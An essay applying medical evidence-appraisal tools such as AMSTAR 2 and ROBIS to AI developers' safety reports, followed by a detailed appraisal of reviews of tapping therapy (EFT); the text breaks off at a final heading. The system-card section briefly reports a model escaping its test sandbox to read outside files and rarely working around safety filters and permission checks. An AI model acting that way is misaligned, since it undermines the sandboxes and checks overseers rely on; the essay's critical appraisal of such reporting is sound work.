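# Judging AI developers' safety reports with the quality tools and conflict-of-interest rules of evidence-based medicine

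## Systematic reviews and developers' safety reports

Evidence-based medicine is the practice of choosing treatments based on research, giving the most weight to the most reliable studies. Over several decades, its practitioners have built tools for judging how reliable a study is. AI developers now publish comparable research. They test their own models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, report the results, and usually conclude that the model is safe enough to release. Readers of medical research have often had to decide how far to trust a favourable report when its author benefits from the conclusion, and readers of AI safety reports now face the same question.

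Anthropic sells its newest Claude model for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and it also writes the safety report on that model. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers have a vested interest in favourable results, and companies under evaluation in any industry have strong incentives to game the process and influence the write-up. These incentives don't make any particular report wrong. A developer also knows its model better than anyone else does, and has its own reasons to find a fault before its customers do.

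### Primary studies, reviews and the tools for judging them

A primary study produces its own data. The standard example in medicine is the randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison group and see which group does better. One trial seldom settles a question, since it may be small or its patients unusual. In a systematic review, researchers therefore find, judge and combine all the research on one question. Before they know the results, they write a protocol that states where they will search, which studies will count and which outcomes matter, because reviewers who pick their studies afterwards can reach almost any answer they like. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers may also pool the numbers statistically, which is called meta-analysis.

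A review inherits the faults of the studies in it. The main worry is risk of bias, the chance that a study's design or conduct pushed its result in one direction. For example, if the staff who rate patients' anxiety know which patients had the treatment and hope that it works, their ratings may drift in its favour without any dishonesty. Selective reporting, which means publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they show, has a similar effect on a whole literature. Adding more patients doesn't fix either problem, since a large biased trial just gives a more precise wrong answer. Bias is described as a risk because a reader can rarely prove that a result is biased, but can often see whether the researchers took the usual precautions.

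For a long time, many reviewers didn't assess the quality of the primary studies. In 1987 Cynthia Mulrow examined 50 review articles from four leading medical journals and found this to be a major failing. None of the articles met all eight of her criteria for scientific quality.

Two kinds of instrument, reporting checklists and appraisal tools, now address such failings, and people often confuse them. A reporting checklist lists what a document must state. The best known for systematic reviews is PRISMA, which replaced an earlier checklist called QUOROM in 2009. Its 27 items run from the title to the funding, and it comes with a flow diagram in which reviewers show how many articles they found, discarded and kept. An appraisal tool is a set of questions for judging how well researchers carried out a study or review. One example is AMSTAR 2, a 16-item tool from 2017 for reviews of healthcare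 interventions.

Reviewers who searched a single database and say so have reported their search properly, but they may still have missed half the trials. Similarly, when Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on AI evaluations, they assessed how thorough the reporting was and did not judge the quality of the work. Under their scheme, a report earns full marks on the item about review if its authors state that nobody reviewed the evaluation and justify the omission. A high score on a reporting checklist therefore means that a reader can see what the authors did, but not necessarily that they did it well. Clear reporting still has to come first, because nobody can appraise a method that the authors left out.

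### What a developer's safety report contains

A developer's safety report is any document in which an AI developer reports and interprets tests of its own model's dangers. The most familiar kind is the system card, which a developer usually publishes at or near a new model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, is dated 17 November, the day the company released its GPT-6.2 Astra model to the public. OpenAI describes its card for GPT-5.6 as a detailed report of its work to understand and mitigate the model's safety risks before deployment.

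The example here is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is dated 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. The two names refer to one model with two levels of protection. Fable is open to everybody and has filters that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic reports tests in seven areas and ran most of them in-house. It has since released version 5.2, but the opening chapters of the newer card follow the same order, judging by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

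The contents of the September card fall under five headings, each with an example here.

| Content | What a reader learns | Example from the September card |
|---|---|---|
| Ability tests | What the model could do in dangerous hands | Scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable |
| Safeguard tests | Whether the protections hold | No evidence of a critical-severity "jailbreak", a technique for getting past the protections, in Fable 5.1 |
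| Behaviour tests | How the model acts when it has some freedom | Rare cases in internal use of the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs |
| Outside evaluators' findings | Whether other organisations saw the same thing | Tests by METR, an AI research organisation, with results that Anthropic calls consistent with its own assessment of the risk from automated AI research |
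| Conclusion | Whether the developer thinks the risk acceptable | A "low" risk of catastrophic harm from the model acting against human intentions |

Anthropic had previously rated the risk in that last entry "very low", and raised the rating because recent incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations had left the company less certain. The card also records that during external testing the model exploited a weakness in its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and read files outside it. Readers who stop at a report's favourable conclusion can miss a good deal of unfavourable evidence.

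A system card usually summarises the work of outside evaluators, meaning organisations other than the developer that test the model or review the developer's evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research. Some evaluators also publish their own accounts. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, SecureBio received access on 26 October, gave preliminary findings on 30 October and a final report on 13 November, and the public release followed on 17 November. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The gap was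 in only one layer of the protection, since the model had refused the task all along when its full production safeguards were on.

### From model cards to risk reports

Developers' safety reports began with the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short record to accompany a trained model. It would list the model's intended uses and its measured performance for different groups of people. Other researchers then proposed similar cards for datasets, whole systems and AI agents.

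Developers later added tests for serious dangers to documents of this sort, and the names for them became less exact. The 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues collected, from October 2023 to February 2025, include cards, research papers and write-ups by outside organisations. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, treat "model card" and "system card" as synonyms. They studied the reports on three leading models from the spring of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports covered possible misuse of the model for chemical or biological weapons. Some other companies had by then published no report on their flagship models.

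By 2026 Anthropic was dividing its safety reporting between two documents. A system card comes out with each release. A risk report comes out on a separate schedule, covers all of the company's models, and explains how their abilities, the threats and the protections fit together. The August 2026 risk report describes the position on 15 July, and the September system card mostly explains what the new model changes, so someone who reads only the card gets only part of the argument. Anthropic now assesses risks partly under a compliance framework that it wrote to meet its obligations under regimes such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

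The text of a card can also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June and opens with a list of corrections from 11 June. The corrected errors include the wrong model name on several figures and the wrong setting for the model's best result on one test. The errors are minor, and listing corrections publicly is better than making them silently, but anyone who appraises a card should note which version they read.

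### Three jobs in one document

In medicine, different people usually run the trials, review them, and decide whether a treatment is safe enough to use. A drug regulator or a panel that writes clinical guidelines makes that final decision. A developer's safety report combines all three tasks in one document. It presents primary studies, summarises them as a review does, and argues that the risk is acceptable. The biology chapter of Anthropic's September card contains a clear example of each.

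One of the primary studies is a planning exercise that Anthropic ran with Frontier Design Group. Five teams, each pairing a PhD-level biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against a fictional engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and its partner concluded that the model's help largely makes up for generalists' lack of expertise, at least in this scenario. The result is only suggestive because the exercise had just five teams.

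The questions a doctor would ask of a trial also suit such a study, including how many people took part, who graded them, and whether the design could have biased the result. AI tests also have some biases of their own. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may decline one it could have answered, and the low score then looks like inability. Anthropic found several of its biology tests prone to this, so it took some scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version that had not been trained to refuse. Drawing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation, and weak elicitation biases a test for dangerous abilities towards the result the developer would like. Even the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes this made no significant difference to its conclusions.

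In the card, Anthropic then has to draw an overall conclusion from many mixed results. On a set of virology questions with images, the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. On a test of designing DNA fragments that evade DNA suppliers' screening systems, it met every criterion for only one of ten disease agents, but Anthropic doubts that this test is a good measure of real-world success and plans to retire it. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. Anthropic concludes that the model may be able to give people with basic technical training significant help in making known weapons, but that it cannot yet replace the rare experts a team would need to develop new ones.

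Systematic reviewers also weigh mixed evidence like this, so a tool for appraising their reviews, such as AMSTAR 2, is the natural starting point for judging how Anthropic does it. The tool fits only loosely, because reviewers in medicine search for studies done mostly by other people, while Anthropic is summarising tests that it chose, and largely ran, itself.

The argument that the risk is acceptable depends on more than these scores. Anthropic treats the model as if it could help with known weapons, and relies on protections: real-time filters, limits on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. It believes that these make the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". OpenAI reasons similarly about GPT-5.6, which it treats as highly capable in both biology and cybersecurity, and concludes that its safeguards sufficiently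 minimise the risks. A reader could accept every test result and still reject either conclusion, because both also depend on who might attempt an attack, how long the protections would hold, and how much risk is tolerable.

Neither a risk-of-bias assessment nor AMSTAR 2 was designed for an argument of this sort. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision on biological weapons for version 5.2 but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher score would have changed it. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM, a reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests, to the three reports of 2025. Some of its criteria address Mowshowitz's complaint by specifying that a developer should state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what evidence would count against its overall conclusion, and whether it registered those conditions beforehand. Because STREAM covers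 only reporting, a developer can satisfy it with a threshold that is far too lenient. Someone still has to judge whether the threshold is sensible, and at present the company that wants to release the model does so first.

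## How AMSTAR 2 rates a review

The original AMSTAR, from 2007, had 11 items and covered only reviews of randomised trials. Ten years later, almost half of published systematic reviews also included non-randomised studies, in which researchers compare people who happened to get a treatment with people who did not. *AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) therefore revised the tool to cover reviews of both kinds of study. An appraiser reads a finished review and answers 16 questions about it. In the first tests, answering them took 15 to 32 minutes per review, not counting the reading.

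"Yes" is always the good answer. Five of the items also allow a "partial yes" for reviewers who met part of the standard, and on three items appraisers can record that the review has no meta-analysis. Shea and colleagues removed the original tool's two other options, "cannot answer" and "not applicable". Under their rule, the answer is "no" if the review doesn't contain what an appraiser needs to rate an item, so reviewers who took a step but didn't report it are rated as if they hadn't taken it. This gives reviewers a good reason to report fully, but it also means that AMSTAR 2, although an appraisal tool, partly measures reporting.

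### The 16 items

The table condenses AMSTAR's online checklist. Asterisks mark the seven critical domains, where a single "no" is enough to lower the overall rating to "low". A review gets a "no" on any item where it falls short of the standard in the table.

| Item | Enough for "partial yes" | Needed for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | Not available | The population, treatment, comparison group and outcome |
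| 2. Protocol* | A written protocol with the question, search strategy, inclusion criteria and risk-of-bias assessment | Also registration, and plans for any meta-analysis and for exploring differences between studies |
| 3. Study designs | Not available | Reasons for including trials, non-randomised studies or both |
| 4. Search* | At least two databases, the search terms, and reasons for limits such as language | Also reference lists, study registries, experts and, where relevant, reports outside journals, with a search no more than 24 months old at completion |
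| 5. Selection of studies | Not available | Two people choose independently and reach consensus, or agree on at least 80% of a sample |
| 6. Data extraction | Not available | Two people reach consensus on the data, or agree on at least 80% of a sample |
| 7. Excluded studies* | A list of every relevant study that the reviewers read in full and rejected | Also a reason for each rejection |
| 8. Included studies | A basic description of patients, treatments, comparisons, outcomes and designs | Also details such as doses, setting and length of follow-up |
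| 9. Risk of bias* | For trials, checks on concealment and blinding; for other studies, on confounding and selection | Also checks on selective reporting and on randomisation (trials) or measurement (other studies) |
| 10. Funding of the studies | Not available | The funder of each study, or a statement that the reviewers looked and the study did not give one |
| 11. Meta-analysis* | Not available | A justification for pooling, suitable weighting, and a search for causes of differing results |
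| 12. Effect of bias on the pooled result | Not available | Only low-risk trials, or an analysis of how risk of bias changes the result |
| 13. Bias in the interpretation* | Not available | Only low-risk trials, or a discussion of how bias may have affected the results |
| 14. Differing results | Not available | No significant differences, or an investigation and discussion of their causes |
| 15. Publication bias* | Not available | A graphical or statistical test, and a discussion of the likely effect |
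| 16. Reviewers' conflicts of interest | Not available | A statement that there are none, or the reviewers' funding and how they managed any conflicts |

Items 1 to 3 concern the question and the plan. A review of herbal medicine for enlarged adenoids, for example, might compare a herbal remedy with a standard drug in children with the condition and measure how freely they can breathe. If the reviewers leave any of these parts open, they can later pick whichever comparison looks best. Under item 2, a review gets a "partial yes" if the reviewers say they had a suitable protocol, but a full "yes" requires a registered protocol that outsiders can look up.

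Soon after publication, Long Ge, Jin-hui Tian and Ke-hu Yang objected that few reviews reported a protocol outside Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews, and asked that appraisers be able to answer "not applicable". Beverley Shea and David Henry, two of the tool's authors, replied in the BMJ's *All rapid responses* that the standard was not excessive, since any review team should have thought about these steps and written them down.

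Items 4 to 8 cover how studies get into the review. A thorough search makes it less likely that the reviewers find only the well-known trials, and two people working separately catch each other's mistakes. Item 7 requires a list of the rejected studies, so that a reader can check whether they would have changed the result. Many reviewers give only general reasons for exclusion, or a flow diagram with the numbers, and name no studies. Shea and Henry confirmed that this earns a "no".

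Three items cover risk of bias. Reviewers have to assess it in the included studies (item 9), test how much it changes the pooled result (item 12), and take it into account in their conclusions (item 13). For trials, the checks include whether the staff who enrolled patients could foresee which group the next patient would join, and whether patients and assessors knew who had received the treatment. For non-randomised studies, the main worry is confounding. People who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't, for instance by being healthier, and the effect of that difference can be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. Reviewers can pass item 9 and still fail item 13 if they grade the trials as weak but recommend the treatment as if the trials were strong.

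The statistical items, 11 and 14, deal with heterogeneity, which means differences between studies' results that are larger than chance would explain. An average of such results can be meaningless unless the reviewers find out why they differ. Reviewers who include both trials and non-randomised studies must also report a separate estimate for each type, because non-randomised studies may include hundreds of thousands of people and can outweigh the trials in a single average.

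Item 15 covers publication bias, which arises when small studies with disappointing results never reach a journal. The usual check is a funnel plot, a graph of each study's result against its precision, where a lopsided shape suggests that studies are missing. This check needs about ten studies, and even then a symmetrical plot doesn't rule out bias. For smaller reviews, Shea and Henry pointed to other steps in the user guide, such as searching harder and calculating how many unpublished studies with no effect would overturn the result. Not all appraisers follow this advice. In *AMSTAR 2 appraisal of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, Li, Asemota and colleagues (2022) report giving most of their "no" answers on item 15 to reviews with fewer than ten studies and no test for publication bias.

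The remaining two items cover money and interests. Shea and colleagues added item 10 because industry-funded studies sometimes favour the sponsor's product in ways that a check of the methods may miss. Item 16 requires reviewers to disclose any conflicts of their own and explain how they managed them. In *A comparison of two assessment tools used in overviews of systematic reviews*, Perry, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) answered "no" to this item for a review whose authors had run all the included studies and did not explain how they had managed that conflict.

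### From 16 answers to one rating

A "no" on a critical domain is a critical flaw, and a "no" on any of the other nine items is a non-critical weakness. Li and colleagues, like many appraisers, treated a "partial yes" as a pass. A short rule then converts the flaws and weaknesses into an overall rating.

| Rating | Critical flaws | Non-critical weaknesses | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|---|
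| High | None | None or one | The review is an accurate and comprehensive summary of the available studies |
| Moderate | None | Two or more | It may be an accurate summary |
| Low | One | Any number | It may not be accurate or comprehensive |
| Critically low | Two or more | Any number | Nobody should rely on it as an accurate and comprehensive summary |

AMSTAR 2 rates how reliably a review summarizes the evidence, not whether the treatment works. Careful reviewers who find only a few poor trials, and report this, can earn a "high" rating even if their review leaves the question unanswered. A review rated "critically low" can still reach the right answer, but readers have little reason to trust it.

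Suppose a team reviews the trials of a drug and meets every standard except disclosing who paid for the review. Appraisers answer "no" on item 16, which is a single non-critical weakness, and the review is still rated "high", even if the drug's manufacturer secretly paid for it. If the review also omits who funded the trials, it gets a second "no", on item 10, and the rating falls to "moderate". A review that discloses all its funding but doesn't list the excluded studies has one critical flaw and is rated "low".

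Shea and colleagues chose as critical the domains that they believe can seriously affect a review's validity. Funding is not one of them, yet they added item 10 because a sponsor's influence on a study may not show up as a flaw in its methods. The same is probably true of reviews, which weakens the argument that funding can be left out because a sponsor can distort a review only through the search, the selection or the analysis, all covered by other items.

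The scheme is advisory, however, and appraisers may change the list of critical domains as long as they do so before they start. Shea and colleagues suggest, for example, that leaving out non-randomised studies could be a critical flaw in a review of a treatment's harms. But a thorough search matters less when reviewers pool a known set of trials from an established research group. Appraisers who consider funding decisive could make items 10 and 16 critical, which would lower the first version of the imaginary drug review from "high" to "low" and the second from "moderate" to "critically low".

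Appraisers may also lower a review from "moderate" to "low" if it has many non-critical weaknesses. They may withdraw a critical flaw if the reviewers supply information that shows the original answer was wrong, so appraisers who contact the reviewers can apply the rule on missing information less strictly.

### Why the answers should not be added up

Shea and colleagues strongly advise against giving one point for each "yes" and comparing the totals, because a total can hide a critical weakness. A review that fails only the items on the protocol and the risk-of-bias assessment would score 14 out of 16 and be rated "critically low", while one that fails all nine non-critical items would score 7 and be rated "moderate" under the basic rule. Many users of the original AMSTAR added up and compared scores, and its website made this easy.

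Shen, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Traditional Chinese medicine for pediatric adenoid hypertrophy*, added up the answers anyway. Their paper is an umbrella review (a review of reviews) covering ten reviews of Chinese medicine for children with enlarged adenoids. They counted a "partial yes" as half a point, and the totals ran from 7 to 12. Two reviews scored 10 for different reasons. One lacked an adequate investigation of publication bias, and the other lacked an adequate assessment of the risk of bias in its trials. A reader who saw only the totals would think the two reviews equally good and would not learn what was wrong with either.

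Shen and colleagues then combined the totals with a reporting score, the consistency of the results, and an assessment of publication bias into a "comprehensive quality score", which ranged from 5.50 to 8.67. This counts publication bias twice, since item 15 already covers it. It also gives higher scores to reviews whose trials agree, although trials can agree because they share the same bias. The top-scoring review earned praise for "strong performance across all dimensions", yet its AMSTAR 2 rating was "low" because, like the other nine reviews, it had no protocol. To their credit, Shen and colleagues based their main conclusion on the ratings, which were all low or critically low, and declined to make a firm clinical recommendation.

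Other teams rate reviews without a total score. *Clinical and Radiographic Outcomes of Calcium-Silicate-Based Materials in Primary-Tooth Pulpotomy* (2026), an umbrella review about treating milk teeth, based its ratings on the pattern of critical and non-critical weaknesses. It rated four reviews critically low, five low and two moderate, and published the answers to all 16 items for each review.

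### How far appraisers agree

A rating isn't much use if it depends on the appraiser. Shea and colleagues tested how well appraisers agreed, using three pairs of appraisers and 54 reviews. One pair had helped to develop the tool and rated 20 reviews of assorted treatments. The other two pairs, experienced appraisers from outside the project, rated 14 reviews on preventing medication errors and 20 on non-drug therapies for Parkinson's disease. All the appraisers worked alone and did not try to reach consensus.

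The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two appraisers agree on 80 of 100 reviews and each answers "yes" half the time, they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If each answers "yes" 90 times, expected chance agreement rises to 82, and the same 80 agreements give a kappa slightly below zero. On the usual scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect.

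Of the 50 kappa values in the test, 46 were moderate or better and 39 were good or better. The pair who helped develop the tool agreed no more often than the outsiders, which suggests that other people can use it from the written guide. Still, all six raters were experienced appraisers, and the values varied a good deal between items.

Perry and colleagues found a similar spread when three appraisers rated 31 reviews of complementary therapies. Median agreement was 0.61 on a statistic related to kappa that is usually higher. Agreement was almost perfect on whether there was a protocol (0.93) and a list of excluded studies (0.97), which are mostly matters of fact. Agreement was only 0.34 on the reviewers' conflicts of interest and 0.19 on whether the reviewers had explained differing results well enough.

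These figures are for single items. The overall rating can be less reliable, because one disagreement about a critical domain may change it. Perry and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pieper and colleagues in which four appraisers rated 30 reviews, and agreement on the overall rating was only 0.30. Teams that need a dependable rating therefore have to agree in advance how to read the vaguer items, and discuss their differences afterwards.

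Agreement between raters also doesn't show that their ratings are right. Two people can agree that a review has no protocol without knowing whether such reviews reach wrong answers more often. Shea and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extensively validate AMSTAR 2. They note that ten of its domains come from the original tool, which had matched an expert panel's overall judgements well, and that much of the new material comes from established Cochrane instruments. That is a fair defence of the individual items, but the list of critical domains was new and rested on their own judgement.

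### ROBIS, and both tools on 200 reviews

The main alternative to AMSTAR 2 is ROBIS (Risk of Bias in Systematic reviews), published in 2016. Shea and Barnaby Reeves worked on both tools. Appraisers using ROBIS can first check that the review fits their own question. They then look for problems in four areas: the criteria for including studies, the search and selection, the collection of data, and the synthesis. Finally, they judge the review as a whole to be at low, high or unclear risk of bias. ROBIS also works for reviews of diagnosis, causes and prognosis, whereas AMSTAR 2 is only for reviews of treatments.

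AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS overlap heavily but differ in ways that matter for favourable reports. ROBIS includes a question about whether the reviewers avoided emphasising results just because they were statistically significant, which helps to catch misleadingly positive conclusions. AMSTAR 2 has no direct equivalent. However, Perry and colleagues note that ROBIS has no items on funding or conflicts of interest, even though these are a possible source of bias. A ROBIS assessment can therefore leave out a sponsor's involvement, which has little effect on an AMSTAR 2 rating either.

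*Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews* (Lunny et al., 2025) applied AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS to the same reviews, with help from 27 trained volunteers. With ROBIS, 81% of the reviews were at high risk of bias. With AMSTAR 2, 73% were low or critically low (10.5% and 62.5%), 7.5% were moderate and 19.5% were high. The two tools gave opposite results for only 18 reviews. An AMSTAR 2 assessment took a median of 51 minutes when the volunteers did it first, and a ROBIS assessment took 64. These times are longer than in most earlier tests, perhaps because the volunteers had to support each answer with a quotation from the review.

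The sample wasn't representative, because Lunny and colleagues included many Cochrane reviews to make sure there would be enough good ones. They expect a random sample would have done worse. Cochrane has strict editorial standards, and 52 of its 68 reviews were rated moderate or high, compared with two of the 132 other reviews.

### When almost every review fails

Li and colleagues found an extreme version of this pattern when they rated 81 reviews of heart-failure treatments, published between 2009 and 2019 in leading medical and cardiology journals. Two were rated low and 79 critically low. Researchers call it a floor effect when a tool gives nearly every review the lowest rating. Such ratings can't help a reader choose between the reviews. Li and colleagues questioned whether the rating rule was reasonable.

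Most of the low ratings came from two items. Only 5% of the reviews passed the item on protocols, and only 5% passed the one on excluded studies, so at least 90% failed both. Failing both is enough for a "critically low" rating, however well a review does on the other items. Many of the teams had started work before AMSTAR 2 existed, under guidelines that required neither a registered protocol nor a full list of rejected studies. Some teams may also have done the required work without reporting it. None of the nine Cochrane reviews in the sample reported a protocol, for example, although Cochrane requires one for every review.

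One reply is that a fault still matters when it is common. If 95% of reviewers give no sign that they set their methods in advance, readers should know, and a more lenient threshold would hide it. Shea and Henry defended the protocol item on similar grounds, and hoped that reviewers would start using the tool as a checklist while they worked.

The ratings do appear to spread out when the reviews differ enough. *Redefining Knee Arthroplasty* (2025), an umbrella review of robot-assisted knee replacement, rated three of its ten reviews high, two moderate, one low and four critically low. All four critically low reviews had failed to assess the risk of bias in their studies, a more serious fault than a missing list. The 200 reviews in Lunny and colleagues' sample were also spread across all four ratings.

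This answers only part of the objection, because much of the variation in ratings among those 200 reviews was between Cochrane reviews and the rest. In a field with few Cochrane reviews, an appraiser should expect most ratings to be low or critically low, which makes the answers to individual items more useful than the overall rating. Even among the heart-failure reviews, 86% passed on the search, 69% on assessing risk of bias and 27% on testing how that risk affected the pooled result. A doctor choosing between two "critically low" reviews can still prefer the one that checked the quality of its trials.

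## What the tool showed about reviews of tapping and acupuncture

Emotional Freedom Techniques (EFT), often called tapping, is a treatment in which people tap on acupuncture points with their fingertips while thinking about something that distresses them. They first rate their distress from 0 to 10. Then they name the problem aloud, say that they accept themselves, and tap the side of the hand, followed by eight other points. They adjust the wording each round as their distress score changes.

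Supporters and critics disagree about whether people get better after EFT and whether the tapping contributes. In acupuncture theory, the tapped points lie on "meridians", energy channels that anatomists have not found in the nerves, muscles or blood vessels. *Clinical EFT as an evidence-based practice* (2022), a review by Dawson Church, Peta Stapleton and two colleagues, likens EFT's focus on the problem to exposure therapy, in which patients face a painful memory until it becomes less distressing, and its statement of acceptance to cognitive therapy. If those parts work, EFT could help people even if the tapping does nothing.

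The argument over the evidence is older than AMSTAR 2. In 2008 David Feinstein, a psychologist and leading supporter, published a favourable review of "energy psychology", the family of therapies that includes EFT. Pignotti and Thyer (2009), in *Some Comments on “Energy Psychology”*, replied that the review omitted important studies with unfavourable results, had no specific inclusion criteria, wrongly described one study as a randomised trial, and lacked disclosure. When Gary Bakker published a critical review in 2013, Feinstein accused him of skewing the data by his choice of studies. Bakker rejected the charge in *A bigger swamp is still a swamp*. An appraisal tool is useful in a dispute like this because it applies the same criteria to every review, whichever side wrote it.

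In 2023 Feinstein published another review, *Integrating the manual stimulation of acupuncture points into psychotherapy*, which relied on favourable meta-analyses. Cassandra Boness, Rory Pfund and David Tolin replied in *Acupressure in psychotherapy as an unsinkable rubber duck* (2024). They applied AMSTAR 2 to three of the meta-analyses and rated all three critically low, which means each had at least two critical flaws.

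These ratings can affect whether American psychologists consider a therapy well supported. A standard from the 1990s required two good independent trials. Tolin and colleagues later proposed criteria that give most weight to systematic reviews, so a therapy with many trials but only poor reviews can meet the older standard and still fail the proposed criteria.

### A review of six trials

After Feinstein's review, Stapleton, Kip and colleagues (2023) published another favourable one, *Emotional freedom techniques for treating post traumatic stress disorder*, which pooled six randomised trials from 2011 to 2016. They measured the effect with Hedges' g, which here is how much more the EFT group improved than the comparison group, in standard deviations. In one trial of 21 veterans, average symptom scores fell from 41 to 25 with EFT and stayed at 36 without it, giving a g of 1.90. Researchers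 usually call a g above 0.8 large.

Four of the trials compared EFT with a waiting list, usual care or no treatment, and their pooled g was about 1.9. Three compared it with established therapies (one trial did both), and their pooled g was 0.27, which was not statistically significant. Stapleton and colleagues infer that EFT works about as well as those therapies. But with only 58 people on each side, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so EFT could be slightly worse or a good deal better. Neither comparison isolates the effect of tapping, because the EFT groups also received the rest of the procedure.

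Pfund, Boness and Tolin (2024) criticised *Emotional freedom techniques for treating post traumatic stress disorder* in a commentary that did not use AMSTAR 2. They objected first that this "updated" review contained almost nothing new. Five of its six trials were already in a 2017 meta-analysis by Sebastian and Nelms, and the sixth had come out in 2015. Anyone counting favourable meta-analyses would therefore count mostly the same patients twice.

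The commentary also says, wrongly, that two trials from the 2017 meta-analysis were left out without a reason. Stapleton and colleagues explain that one trial had no data on its comparison group from before those patients switched to EFT, and that the other used the Impact of Events scale and so did not measure post-traumatic stress disorder directly. For the second trial they appear to cite the wrong paper, a study of stress hormones, which may be why their critics missed the explanation. Their reason for excluding that trial is weak, because they had set out to include trials on "the symptoms of trauma or PTSD" and the scale measures distress after a traumatic event.

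Pfund and colleagues also point out that all six trials used patients' own reports of their symptoms, and conclude that the reviewers cannot claim any effect on the disorder or its symptoms. This conclusion goes too far, because a questionnaire can measure symptoms even if it can't establish a diagnosis. A more serious problem is that the patients knew whether they had been treated, so their hopes for the therapy could have influenced their answers.

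### Scoring five items

The table gives scores for the review by Stapleton and colleagues on five AMSTAR 2 items. This report's author was the only appraiser. Asterisks mark critical domains.

| Item | What Stapleton and colleagues report | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Protocol* | They agreed the methods in November 2021, before starting, and made no significant changes. They mention no registration | Partial yes at best |
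| 7. Excluded studies* | Numbers of excluded records for each reason, and references for two trials they dropped | No |
| 9. Risk of bias* | Ratings of all six trials in the five areas of Cochrane's tool for trials | Yes |
| 15. Publication bias* | No test, because there were too few trials. They list the problem as a limitation | No |
| 16. Reviewers' conflicts of interest | A university grant, the interests of two authors, and who carried out which task | Yes |

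The answer to item 2 depends on how strictly the appraiser reads it. In its *AMSTAR-2 Appendix E2* (2025), the Australian Department of Health credited seven reviews of acupressure with a question, a search strategy, inclusion criteria and a risk-of-bias assessment, and marked all seven "partial yes". A similarly generous appraiser could give the review by Stapleton and colleagues the same rating. A stricter one would answer "no", because Stapleton and colleagues never mention a written protocol.

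The "no" on item 7 is clearer. After discarding 56 of 70 records, the reviewers dropped eight more trials because of missing comparison data, and they don't list those trials. Together with the "no" on item 15, that makes two critical flaws, so the review is rated "critically low". An appraiser who was generous on item 2 and excused item 15 because six trials are too few for a funnel plot could raise the rating to "low" at most.

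The review has worse problems on the two items it passes than on the ones it fails. Item 9 requires reviewers to assess risk of bias with a satisfactory method, and they did. But Church, one of the two people who made the ratings, was also the first author of two of the six trials. Stapleton and colleagues explain that the other four trials lost marks in one area because therapists can't be unaware of which therapy they are giving. Church's two trials got the better rating of "low" in that area, although their therapists couldn't have been unaware either. The article doesn't explain the difference, though there may be a good reason for it.

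Other ratings also look generous. The reviewers gave five of the six trials a "low" risk for how they measured the outcome, even though patients rated themselves. They gave one trial a "low" risk for missing data, although the pooled analysis uses results from only 27 of its 46 patients. They also write that every trial would have been at low risk if the question about therapists were set aside, but according to their own table, four of the six would still have raised concerns in other areas.

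Item 16 has a similar gap. Stapleton and colleagues disclosed some interests and, to manage them, had an author they describe as independent do the meta-analysis and another repeat the searches. Church declared income from publications and presentations about EFT. Stapleton declared only that she "may lead clinical research trials in the topic".

Pfund and colleagues found a paid EFT programme for weight loss on Stapleton's website. The site also calls her EFT trials the most significant contribution of her research career. The journal asks authors to declare any relationship that readers might think had influenced the work, so the conflict-of-interest statement should have included the programme. Two other authors represent an organisation that trains people in EFT. The article mentions this in its discussion, but its formal statement lists them among those with no commercial or financial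 relationships to declare.

The statement also does not mention that Stapleton and Church had edited a collection for the same journal. *The future of psychology* (Stapleton, Baumann and Church, 2023) gives the collection's table of contents, which includes a paper on energy psychology by Feinstein. Whether they needed to declare this is debatable. The paid programme is a clearer omission, and no appraiser could have found out about the programme from the article alone.

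### The supporters' replies

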